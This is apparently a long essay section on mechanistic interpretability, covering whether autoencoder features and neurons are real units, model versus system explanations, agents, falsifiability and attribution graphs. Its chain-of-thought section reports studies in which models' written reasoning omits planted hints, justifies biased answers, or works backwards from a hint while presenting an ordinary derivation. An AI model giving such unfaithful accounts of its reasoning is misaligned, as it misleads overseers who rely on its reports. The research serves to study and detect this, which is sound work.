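A feature that appears in several dictionaries may still not be part of the network's mechanism. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can produce features that do well on the usual overall scores, possibly because the text already has the right kind of structure. A recurring feature may therefore reflect the data more than anything the network learned to compute.

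Statistical tests do not close this gap. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested which of the 512 most active features of an autoencoder for a small language model helped predict whether a film review was positive. Enkhbayar made an artificial copy of each feature, with similar correlations to the other features but no connection of its own to the reviews' sentiment, and kept only the features that clearly predicted better than their copies. This left 129 features, with at most 10% expected to be false discoveries. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature for French text could be real and have nothing to do with film reviews. The test shows only that the 129 features meet Harding's condition of information, because it did not check whether the model uses them.

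### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which takes no side on which units are better, lists some advantages of reading neurons directly. This method doesn't need a second network, whose training might introduce artifacts, and researchers can remove a neuron from the model to see what it does.

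In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the most ambitious claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata co-wrote early papers on polysemantic neurons but now thinks researchers misread the evidence. He counts the positive and negative ranges of a neuron's activation separately and calls each a "neuron pole". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

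Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to a pattern called recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually comes to detect things related to what it first detected. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Cammarata has a similar explanation for the famous cat and car neuron. Cammarata thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

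The 90% figure is not directly comparable with earlier ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons, but it studied an older model, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The model stayed the same, so this large change came from better tools and different standards.

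*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons do to a model's output as well as what activates them. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for questions about both password-cracking software and the author of a Gospel, which makes it look polysemantic. But in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", because the answers are John the Ripper and John the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

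This result depends on what determines a neuron's meaning. Williams and colleagues say philosophy could help with several questions, including whether what a pattern represents depends on its causes, its effects or both. The "John" neuron has at least two meanings if its causes determine what it represents, but one if its effects do.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, traced both the causes and the effects in another Qwen model. Most neurons had a single role or one role that far outweighed the others, though the researchers acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that steering a model's behaviour with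 neurons worked about as well as methods that require extra training. These experiments are better evidence than correlations that neurons meet the condition of use.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is not convinced that much has changed overall. IBTimes UK quotes his view that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Hindustan Times reports his concern that understanding some of what each neuron does will not guarantee a complete understanding. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something quite different when it fires with a neuron for socks.

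Neurons undoubtedly exist, so in one sense an explanation in terms of neurons easily meets the ontic requirement. Researchers disagree about whether the labels they give neurons are true, and whether individual neurons are the units a network computes with. Evidence from late 2026 makes both claims considerably more plausible for MLP neurons than most researchers had thought. It does not support the same claims about single entries in the residual stream, and it does not rule out that a network also computes with larger patterns of many neurons.

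### One true decomposition or many?

Much of this research assumes that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Williams and colleagues call this the "One True Decomposition" assumption and find it in influential surveys of the field, which refer to "ground truth" features and to carving networks at their joints.

Explanatory pluralism is the view that scientists often need several overlapping models for different purposes. A biologist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step when studying a reflex, and as a mechanism made of ion channels when studying the cell. On this view, neither level is more real than the other, and feature splitting is not necessarily a failure. A dictionary with one feature for dogs and a dictionary with separate features for poodles and terriers could both be right, and which is better depends on whether the researcher wants to control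 outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

This argument is persuasive about levels of detail, but decompositions can also disagree in other ways. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random initial weights have the same size and purpose, so a difference in purpose cannot explain why most of their features differ. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it matches a unique real structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could agree that there are many good decompositions, but they could not accept one that names parts the network lacks, even if it is useful.

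### Precision, metrics and prior concepts

Even if the parts are real, researchers have to choose which of them to mention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations value-laden because the right amount of detail depends on what someone wants to do. They extend Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim about scales of precision with Nora Belrose's point that the researcher also has to choose how to measure precision.

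The choice of measure can change which explanation is best. Suppose one explanation of a layer accounts for 99% of the variation in its activations, but the missing 1% includes the direction that determines whether the model refuses a request. Another explanation accounts for 95% and includes that direction. The second may be more precise about the model's answers even though it is less precise about the activations.

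Similarly, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Researchers can reasonably ignore those weak activations when studying what a model mainly does, but perhaps not when looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

Explanations are also theory-laden, meaning they depend on the researcher's assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and lie along straight directions, even though the method seems to find features without human guidance. Researchers who use versions that keep only the strongest features for each input also assume that weak features are seldom important.

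The problem also applies to neurons. Whether "pointed shape" is one concept or a mixture of cats, cars and flames depends on which concepts a person starts with. Cammarata says the exact share of neurons with a single job depends on what one counts as one thing and how many weak activations one includes. But which images a neuron responds to doesn't depend on these choices, and people can check a proposed description against new images.

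### Parts that people might not understand

A part of a network could be real and important but impossible for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this with two sets, *C*ₘ for the concepts a machine uses and *C*ₕ for the concepts people have. People could learn some of the concepts that are in *C*ₘ but not in *C*ₕ from a good explanation. The rest, which no explanation could convey, are "alien concepts". If a network relied on many of them, no one could understand it from an accurate account of its parts.

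Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a conjecture about how much people can understand of an intelligence in a certain "explanatory complexity class". The strong version holds that they can understand everything important for its behaviour, and the weak version that they can understand most of it. Both assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, and aids such as external memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak version is true.

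Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the idea from the physicist David Deutsch and compare it with the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps any mind above a certain threshold can likewise understand any other of the same class. The comparison is weak, because a person can simulate a network by working through its arithmetic without understanding it. They have not yet defined an explanatory complexity class, so nobody can say which networks the conjecture covers or what would refute it.

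Chess provides some encouraging evidence. Lisa Schut and other researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play better than any human, and showed examples of them to four grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better on new positions that involved the same concepts. But the researchers had first kept only the concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the experiment shows that some unfamiliar concepts can be taught, but not how many can't.

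## Why explain the model and not the whole AI system?

A chatbot or an AI agent contains a neural network and other software that feeds the network its input and acts on its output. The model-level requirement in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition leaves this software out. A researcher could therefore explain the network completely, naming only parts that really exist, and still not know why the chatbot or agent did what it did.

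### Where the network ends

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the model as ending at the network's output distribution. Adding even a rule for picking one token from that distribution turns the model into a system, and more elaborate systems add tools or a memory.

Suppose a network gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. How often a user sees "no" depends on the rule for picking the answer:

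| Rule | Share of runs that give "no" |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (always take the most probable token) | 0% |
| Sampling (pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities) | 40% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 31% |
| Majority vote over five samples | 32% |

Temperature is a setting that makes sampling more or less random. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16 after squaring, then 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling.

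The network's weights, activations and output distribution are the same in every row. A model-level explanation would show why the network gives "no" a probability of 0.4, but not why one user got "no" and another got "yes". That difference depends on the rule and, with sampling, on a random number.

The difference grows with longer outputs, because each token the software picks becomes part of the network's next input. Suppose a model starts a geometry problem with algebra 70% of the time and with a drawing 30% of the time, and then reaches the right answer in 20% of cases after algebra and 90% after a drawing. A system that samples is right in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 41% of cases. A system that always starts with the more probable method is right in only 20%. In general,

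P(answer | question) = Σ P(text | question) × P(answer | question, text)

where the sum runs over all the texts the system might write before it answers. The network supplies the probabilities on the right, one token at a time, but no single run of the network computes the sum. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, tests of AI capabilities usually measure systems, and the results depend heavily on prompts and tools.

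### Reasons for studying the network alone

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the restriction to neural networks as a historical accident, and they do not argue that networks are more worth explaining than systems. They suggest that a new field could study systems, possibly building on interpretability research.

Starting with the network also has practical advantages. Programmers can read the code for the rest of a simple system because they wrote it, but nobody wrote the network's algorithm. Experiments on a network are exactly repeatable, whereas a system that samples may answer differently each time, and one that browses the web may give a different answer because a page has changed. An explanation of a network is also useful for every product that contains that network.

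Whole AI systems have mechanisms too. An agent has parts (a network, a memory and tools) that do different things and depend on one another in an organised way. An agent therefore fits the new mechanists' definition of a mechanism as well as a heart does, and a heart is one part of the circulatory system.

The boundary between the model and the rest of the system also depends partly on design. A developer could add a final layer that sets the largest probability to 1 and all the others to 0. Greedy decoding would then be part of the network, so an explanation of it would be model-level, although users would notice no change.

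### Written reasoning as a cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side squared is 25 + 144 = 169, so the third side is 13 and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

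Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify reading a chain of thought as a system-level explanation. This fits their definition, since the chain exists only because software picked its tokens and fed them back to the network. But the chain also helps cause the answer. When the network produces the final "30", the line that ends in 30 is already in its input. A model-level explanation of that token might be that an attention head copied the number from the line above. This could be correct and still leave out the geometry, which the network did in earlier runs.

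Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Anchors* that mechanistic methods often examine a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output distribution. They consider this too fine-grained for reasoning models, which read their own output. The reasoning chains in their experiments averaged 4,208 tokens, and each token required another run.

A chain of thought might therefore seem to be the better explanation, as well as the more readable one. Barez and colleagues define a faithful chain as a correct causal abstraction of the computation behind the answer. It may leave out details, but it has to meet four conditions:

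- **Causal relevance.** Changing a step should affect the answer. If the model gives the same answer after someone replaces a step with its opposite, the step did no work.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer should result from the stated reasoning and not from something else that the reasoning only justifies afterwards.
- **Completeness.** The chain should include every critical cause of the answer.
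- **Soundness.** The reasoning should follow proper standards, such as those of logic.

Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required because a model can reason badly. The second position is more plausible, since a faithful explanation of bad reasoning has to include its errors.

### Tests with planted hints

The most common test of faithfulness adds a hint to the question. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version. The researchers choose open-ended questions that the model answers correctly, add a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and count the cases in which the model switches to that answer. A second model then checks whether the chain acknowledges the hint's influence:

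score = (switches that the chain attributes to the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

If a hint changes 50 answers and is acknowledged in 10 of the corresponding chains, the score is 20%. The hint is almost certainly a cause of each switch, because the model answered correctly without it and is unlikely to pick the same wrong answer by chance.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and other researchers tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, by planting answers in the prompts as hints. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Miles Turpin and others had found a similar problem in 2023. They put the correct choice in the same position in all the multiple-choice example questions, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, which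 reduced their accuracy by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

These results show that chains of thought often fail the completeness condition. They are weaker evidence that the written steps had no effect on the answer, because a hint might have led the model to write a misleading calculation that then produced the answer. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness, but still consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

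Model-level methods can reveal when a system's own account of its reasoning has the order of events wrong. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Jack Lindsey and others in which a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its chain of thought looked like an ordinary derivation, with an intermediate value of 0.8. By tracing the computation inside the network, the researchers found that the model had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

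Chains of thought can also contain errors that do not affect the answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates a triangle's longest side as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct value of 13. Following the written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so the model must have obtained 13 in a way the chain does not describe.

Researchers nevertheless often rely on a model's chain of thought as an explanation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought reasoning from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's reasoning. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 40% (14 of 35).

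### Hidden dependence between steps

Newer tests do not need a planted hint. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, first identify which earlier steps a given step needs for its justification. They then measure how much the model's predictions depend on those steps and how much they depend on the rest of the chain:

unfaithfulness = dependence on other earlier steps / dependence on all earlier steps

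For example, a reasoning chain might present its answer as following from step 5 alone. If the model's prediction still depends on step 2 when step 5 is held fixed, the chain does not show all the support the model uses.

Liu and colleagues found that hidden dependence at the final answer was associated with greater uncertainty about that answer, both in mathematical problems and in questions that required combining several facts. This dependence had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was correct. A high rate of correct answers is therefore poor evidence that a model's reasoning can be trusted.

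Different tests of faithfulness may also measure different things. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides them into contextual, parametric and mechanistic tests. A parametric test, for example, makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. The thesis reports that contextual and parametric faithfulness are related but asymmetric, and that training a model to improve on one measure may not improve it on another. A single faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

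### Resampling sentences

If the sentences in a chain are causes, researchers can intervene on them. Bogdan and colleagues did this with a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten difficult mathematics questions and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each, with an average of 144 sentences per chain. For each sentence, they let the model finish the problem 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it. They kept the runs in which the model wrote something different in meaning and calculated

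importance = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if replacing the sentence makes no difference to the answers.

Sentences containing plans or doubts about earlier work had more influence than sentences containing calculations, probably because once a model has chosen a plan, it will do the necessary calculations whatever words it uses. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, had suggested the opposite.

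One question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20 bits, from five digits at four bits each. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit needs only three bits and the answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of finishing with the right answer rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after this sentence did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

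Bogdan and colleagues also intervened inside the network by blocking attention to one sentence, and measured the effect on later ones. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, though the average correlation was only 0.20. The two methods need not agree closely, because resampling includes indirect effects through other sentences. Blocking attention may also put the network into states it would not normally reach.

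Resampling can underestimate a sentence's effect if the model soon writes the same idea again. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore proposes measuring what happens when the idea is absent from the whole chain of thought, which may require removing it several times.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked whether a reader could tell which steps matter. They defined a step's advantage as

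advantage = P(final answer | text so far and this step) − P(final answer | text so far)

In one reasoning chain, two sentences began by suggesting that the model might have made an error. One had no effect, while the other raised the probability of the eventual answer from about 52% to about 94%. When Du and colleagues asked other AI models to find the important steps from the text, the best scored one ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task did much better on chains that ended in wrong answers but were still poor at finding the important steps in chains that ended in correct answers.

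They also repeated the hint test on 100 moral dilemmas with a small reasoning model. At least one step clearly changed the probability of the final answer in 58% of the model's chains without a hint, but in only 15% with one. Even sentences that mentioned the hint often had no effect, so a chain can pass the acknowledgement test without influencing the answer.

However, a step can have a low advantage and still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. It might need to write down the intermediate results, but since it would write them on every run, none of them would change the probability of success. Resampling gives causal knowledge in Woodward's sense, because it shows which choices in a text made a difference, but it does not show how the network carries out any step.

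### Agents

An agent repeats a loop in which the network chooses an action and the action changes what the network sees next:

action = network(history, current page)

next page = website(current page, action)

A model-level explanation covers the top line. Explaining why a task failed after 20 actions also requires the bottom line and the contents of the history at each step.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. On each page, the agent received a list of possible actions and had to choose one. Across 300 tasks, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, while looking for a used Tesla, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed.

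A linear probe, which adds up weighted activations, could partly predict these errors before the model wrote anything. Given one invented action and one valid action, it ranked them correctly 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along a direction found by a probe corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. But when the researchers changed the list from JSON to numbered text, the probe became much less accurate and the correction much weaker. The direction seems to have depended partly on the list's format.

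Attempts to find the responsible components were less successful. The best combination of changes to attention heads and MLPs corrected only 8.9% of the errors. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many components, which violates an assumption behind much research on circuits.

The loop caused further problems. Activation patching needs two runs that differ in one controlled way, but an agent's valid and invented actions usually came from different pages, with different histories. When the researchers made a pair by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen, the agent invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after one step. Scrambling the list did not always work either, because in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its history.

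Only some of these results count against model-level explanation. The list was in the network's input, so the network's preference for an action outside it is a model-level fact, and the responsible components could be hard to find in any complicated task. But a patching experiment on one step cannot explain how the history came to contain a bad plan. Aghzal and colleagues therefore want methods that follow a decision across several steps as well as across layers.

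Some of what explains an agent's behaviour may lie outside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a feature might only point to a process elsewhere in the system. For instance, if an agent keeps its plan in a file, the network might contain a feature for consulting the file but nothing that corresponds to the plan until it reads the file.

### Groups of agents

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think groups of agents are an especially difficult case, because a group can have properties that are hard to explain by studying its members separately. They compare such groups to flocks of birds and well-functioning markets.

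An explanation of a single model can leave out behaviour that arises when it interacts with other models. Suppose two agents sell the same book online. One always charges 10% more than its rival, and the other always charges 1% less. After each has changed its price once, the second agent's price is 1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089 times what it was, so a starting price of £20 reaches about £47 after ten rounds. Neither agent has a goal or a rule of raising prices without limit, and a complete explanation of one network would not be enough to predict the rise.

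The rise follows from the two pricing rules and each agent's response to the other. Model-level research could establish the rules, for example by finding out how each network uses its rival's price, but someone also has to describe how the agents interact. With thousands of agents that write free text to one another, this description could be much harder to find than either rule.

### Whether to keep the restriction

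The explanation of the book prices identifies real parts, describes step by step how they produce the result, and would be wrong if the prices stopped rising while the agents kept following their rules. It meets every requirement in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition except the requirement to be model-level. It would be odd not to call it mechanistic, since philosophers apply the word to hearts, cells and whole organisms.

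The best argument for keeping the restriction is that it discourages people from treating a readable account of a system as an account of the network, as some published research has done with chains of thought. But the other requirements already exclude the bad explanations. They rule out a chain of thought that omits a cause, such as a decisive hint, or that describes a calculation the model never did. Either chain would be an equally poor explanation of the system.

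A better rule would require every explanation to specify what it explains. An explanation of a network would specify the weights and the range of inputs. An explanation of a system would also specify the decoding rule, prompts, tools and environment, because changing any of these can alter the system's behaviour while the network stays the same.

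## Which interpretability methods give explanations of this kind, and does it matter?

Researchers usually choose a method before they have an explanation, and the method limits the kind of explanation they can reach. Some methods find patterns in a network's activations, while others trace causes from the input to the output. Researchers can therefore use Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four requirements to sort methods as well as explanations. Early interpretability research often neglected the fourth requirement, falsifiability.

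### Falsifiability

An explanation is falsifiable if it rules out some possible test result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate this with explanations of the seasons, adapted from David Deutsch. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" is unfalsifiable because it fits any weather. In another Greek story, the world turns cold each year while the goddess Demeter's daughter is away in the underworld. This story is falsifiable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once. Australia has summer while Athens has winter, so the story is false.

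Claims about networks differ in the same way. The claim that an attention head "contributes to the model's grasp of context" is compatible with any answer the model gives, with or without the head. A more specific claim is that the head copies a name to the output, so deleting it will make the model choose the wrong name. If the model still chooses the right name after the deletion, that claim is wrong.

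If the model still outputs the right name, the researcher might reply that another head took over. Kevin Wang and colleagues did find backup heads in GPT-2 that took over from the usual name movers after the researchers disabled them. The reply is falsifiable if the researcher identifies the backup and predicts that deleting both heads will cause the mistake. But no result could refute the claim if the researcher can always appeal to an unidentified backup.

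In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) blamed a shortage of clear, testable hypotheses for misleading conclusions in the field. One of their two main examples was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. A typical method calculates how much the score for "cat" would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the map highlights the cat's ears, a person will probably find this a sensible reason for the answer.

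If a saliency map shows what a trained network has learned to detect, it should change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018 and found that many saliency methods produced nearly identical maps before and after. The maps also often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image without using the network. People notice edges too, so the maps looked convincing whether or not they revealed anything about the network.

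The claim about the maps was falsifiable, and tests showed it was false for those methods. Leavitt and Morcos objected that researchers had trusted appealing pictures without checking them in this way. They had a similar worry about pictures meant to show the input that most activates a single neuron. If a neuron responds most strongly to random static, a program that searches for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

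### Methods that find patterns

Even an accurate saliency map would not be a mechanistic explanation. It relates the network's own output to real pixels but leaves out everything between them. A probe, which reads a property from a network's activations, is not a mechanistic explanation either, because it shows only that the information is present.

Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups of similar items, then uses the network's behaviour on a typical member of each group to predict its behaviour on the rest. A researcher could sort medical scans into 20 groups and predict that the network will give every scan the same diagnosis as the most central scan in its group. More groups would make the predictions more accurate but the explanation longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify clustering as falsifiable, because the predictions can fail, but not as causal-mechanistic.

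They say that sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary, only partly provide explanations of this kind. An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network, so it can supply parts for a causal explanation but doesn't show how they connect. Researchers separately dispute whether its features are the network's real parts.

Concept-based methods start from a concept that people already have. In a method by Been Kim and colleagues, the user collects pictures of stripes, finds the direction in the activations that separates them from other pictures, and calculates whether a small step in that direction raises the score for "zebra". The result shows how sensitive the score is to that direction, but not how the network detects stripes or gets from stripes to zebras. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore class concept-based research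 as not causal-mechanistic.

### Methods that put internal states into words

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed interpreting AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a file is missing or wanting to finish a task. One goal is "thought logging", which means recording all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. An entry might include an agent's belief that the file is missing and its intention to create a new one.

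Ayonrinde and Jaburi also class this approach as not causal-mechanistic. That seems right for a log that only lists an agent's beliefs and intentions, without showing how one led to the next. But Chalmers wants to interpret a system's mechanisms in this way as well as its behaviour. If researchers located each entry in the activations and showed by intervention that changing the belief changed the intention, the entries could become steps in a causal explanation.

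Other methods use a language model to describe activations. Patchscopes copies an activation into a separate run of a model, with a prompt that leads the model to describe the activation's content. LatentQA trains a model on activations paired with questions and answers. The trained model can then answer questions about new activations, such as whether a chatbot is treating its user as a beginner.

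The descriptions are easy to read but may be guesses. If the activation contains much of the user's message, the describing model could infer what a chatbot would probably conclude from the message without detecting that conclusion in the activation. A researcher can test a description by changing the activation and checking whether the chatbot's behaviour changes accordingly. Even a description that passes this test covers only one internal state and leaves out the steps before and after it.

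### Methods that intervene

Steering changes a network's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Aghzal and colleagues used it to correct a web agent's invented actions. Their success shows that the direction can affect the output, but it doesn't show how the network normally computes or uses that direction.

Circuit discovery looks for the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a task. It builds on activation patching, which replaces an internal value with its value from another input. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated much of the work with an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC goes through the connections from the output back to the input, replaces the value each one carries, and removes the connection if the output barely changes.

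Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three common criteria for the result. A circuit is faithful if it does the task as the whole network does. It is complete if the two also respond alike to damage:

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| is small for every set *K* of the circuit's components

Here *C* is the circuit, *M* is the whole network and *F* measures performance on the task. Suppose heads A and B can each do a task alone. A circuit containing only A scores 1, the same as the network, so it is faithful. But if A is deleted from both the circuit and the network, the circuit scores 0 while the network still scores 1 by using B, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both heads is complete. It also meets the third criterion, minimality, which requires each component to affect performance in at least some circumstances. B meets this requirement because deleting it lowers the circuit's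 score once A is gone.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count circuits as causal-mechanistic explanations, but they mean circuits that match an algorithm people understand. Many published circuits are closer to a list of components and connections. Such a list shows where the computation happens but not what each part computes, so on its own it would not be a causal-mechanistic explanation.

An intervention can also produce the same type of failure as the one being explained, but for a different reason. When Aghzal and colleagues amplified one MLP tenfold, a valid action turned into a meaningless string beginning "VA R-1000000000". The agent's ordinary mistakes were sensible requests for things the page did not have, such as a search box for cars. Both count as invented actions, but amplifying the MLP did not reproduce the mistake that needed explaining.

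### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs come closer than most methods to a step-by-step account of how a large model reaches an answer. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the current version in 2025. A researcher builds a graph in four stages:

1. Train a transcoder for each MLP in the model. A transcoder reads what enters the MLP and predicts what comes out, using only a few active features from a large dictionary. (A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reproduces the same activations that it reads.)
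2. Put the transcoders in place of the MLPs. The result is a substitute model, usually called a replacement model.
3. Run one prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed. The contributions of earlier features to later ones then simply add up, so the researcher can calculate each one.
4. Remove the weak contributions, group similar features and label them.

In a well-known example, Anthropic's researchers asked a model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" led to "Texas", which led to "Austin", and features for "capital" also contributed to "Austin".

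The graph directly describes the substitute model, which can reach the same answer as the original by different steps. This can happen with cross-layer transcoders, which many researchers use and whose features read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. Suppose the original model activates "Texas" in an early layer and uses it to find "Austin" in a later one. A cross-layer feature for "Dallas" could write "Texas" into the early layer and "Austin" into the later one. The outputs would be right at both layers, but the graph would show two separate effects of "Dallas" instead of the chain the original model uses.

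### How well the substitute matches the original

Ameisen and colleagues reported that their largest substitute model, which replaces all of the original's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, had the same top prediction as the original on about 50% of prompts. This is far better than chance, because a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, but the substitute still often gives a different answer.

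Researchers make up the difference with error corrections. If an MLP outputs 10 for some prompt and the transcoder predicts 8, they add 2. The corrected substitute then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because the researchers added whatever was missing. The corrections appear in the graph as unexplained nodes, and they differ from one prompt to the next.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines a graph's replacement score as the share of the influence from input to output that flows through features rather than these nodes. A second measure, completeness, is how much of each node's input comes from features or input tokens rather than corrections. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 for GPT-2 and the small model Llama-3.2-1B.

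The lower figure is more relevant to a full explanation because small gaps compound across steps. If 95% of the input to every node is accounted for, about 81% (0.95⁴) of the influence through a four-step chain is free of corrections. Nearly a fifth would start from something unexplained.

Results for images are similar. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes an image generator in which transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs without any corrections. For the prompts shown, the pictures kept their overall composition and object placement, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but worse when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image.

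These figures mostly concern outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, also compared the computations. They measured how each output of a layer would change if each input changed slightly, and did the same for the transcoder that imitates the layer. On a scale where 1 means the two patterns of change have the same proportions and 0 means they are unrelated, a transcoder for Google's Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. The transcoder could predict much of the layer's output but responded quite differently to small changes in the input.

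Nearly all the agreement came from what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, which each copy a single neuron's input and output directions. These features alone scored about as well as the whole transcoder, while the remaining features scored only 0.05. In some of the transcoders they trained, many of the other features also stayed close to their random starting directions.

The researchers then tried a simpler substitute, which kept only a layer's most active neurons and added one trained linear correction to their combined output. With this substitute, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the layer's activations were reproduced less accurately. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

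Transcoder features detected rare, specific patterns better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the single feature and the single neuron that best detected the phrase, then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained it. The text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in almost none for neurons. But the researchers are unsure how far the original model represents such phrases as separate units, so the transcoder may have added the phrase-specific features.

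These experiments do not establish whether cross-layer transcoders follow the original model's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only two and found that features writing heavily to later layers tended to match neurons less well. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not follow that computation. Their comparison of small changes also does not test larger interventions.

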